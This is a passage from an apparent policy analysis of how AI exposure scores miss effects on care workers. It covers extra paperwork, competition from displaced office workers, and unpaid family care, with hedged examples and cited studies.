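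Added paperwork is even harder to assess. A home care agency might introduce software that drafts visit notes, then ask carers to check every draft or to record more details because recording has become easier. The software would speed up one task but make the carer's day longer. An exposure score would reflect only the faster task, and only if the official task list included her paperwork.

In care and cleaning, exposure scores most clearly miss certain kinds of harm, such as less control over work and heavier workloads, because they aren't designed to measure them. A government therefore makes a mistake if it reads low exposure as a sign that AI doesn't affect these workers. How many workers are affected, and how badly, will remain uncertain until someone measures workloads and schedules before and after AI software is introduced.

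### Competition from displaced office workers

Care workers could also be harmed when AI displaces workers in other occupations. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care, which could change how vulnerable workers in both occupations are, even though AI can do little child care. If 50 former office clerks apply for care jobs in a town with 500 carers, employers can fill vacancies without raising pay, and people who would otherwise have got those jobs may have to look elsewhere.

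The first part of this chain has historical support. After telephone companies automated switchboards, many young women took waitressing and office jobs. It is less clear whether their arrival lowered other waitresses' pay, and current pay data can't easily show whether AI is having a similar effect. Most studies compare pay in jobs exposed to AI with pay in unexposed jobs. If displaced workers held down pay in the unexposed jobs, pay would be lower in both groups, and the difference between them could stay near zero.

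The size of the effect would depend on demand for care. If an aging population needs many more carers, the sector might absorb former clerks with little effect on pay, and patients would benefit from the extra staff. Competition from displaced workers is therefore a plausible risk to care workers, but so far it is only a prediction.

### Unpaid care

Someone who looks after an elderly parent at home does much the same work as a paid carer but has no occupation, employer or wage. Indices built from lists of occupations have no score for her, payroll records don't include her, and a measure weighted by wages would give her work a weight of zero. None of these omissions depends on how anyone rates her skill.

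It can also hide benefits. If an AI system takes over a daughter's phone calls to insurers and pharmacies, she gains time and loses no income, whereas a paid worker might lose her job to the same system. Families would be harmed by changes that give them more to do. A hospital might use remote monitoring to send patients home sooner and leave relatives to check the equipment and respond to its alarms. The hospital would record a saving in staff time, but the relatives' extra hours would appear only in a time-use survey.

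Paid care work can also conflict with unpaid care at home. Goldman and colleagues warn that unpredictable schedules make it difficult for workers to care for their own families. If scheduling software changes a nursing assistant's shift at short notice, she may have to find someone else to collect her children or give up the shift. If she turns down enough shifts and eventually leaves, her employer will probably record that she resigned.
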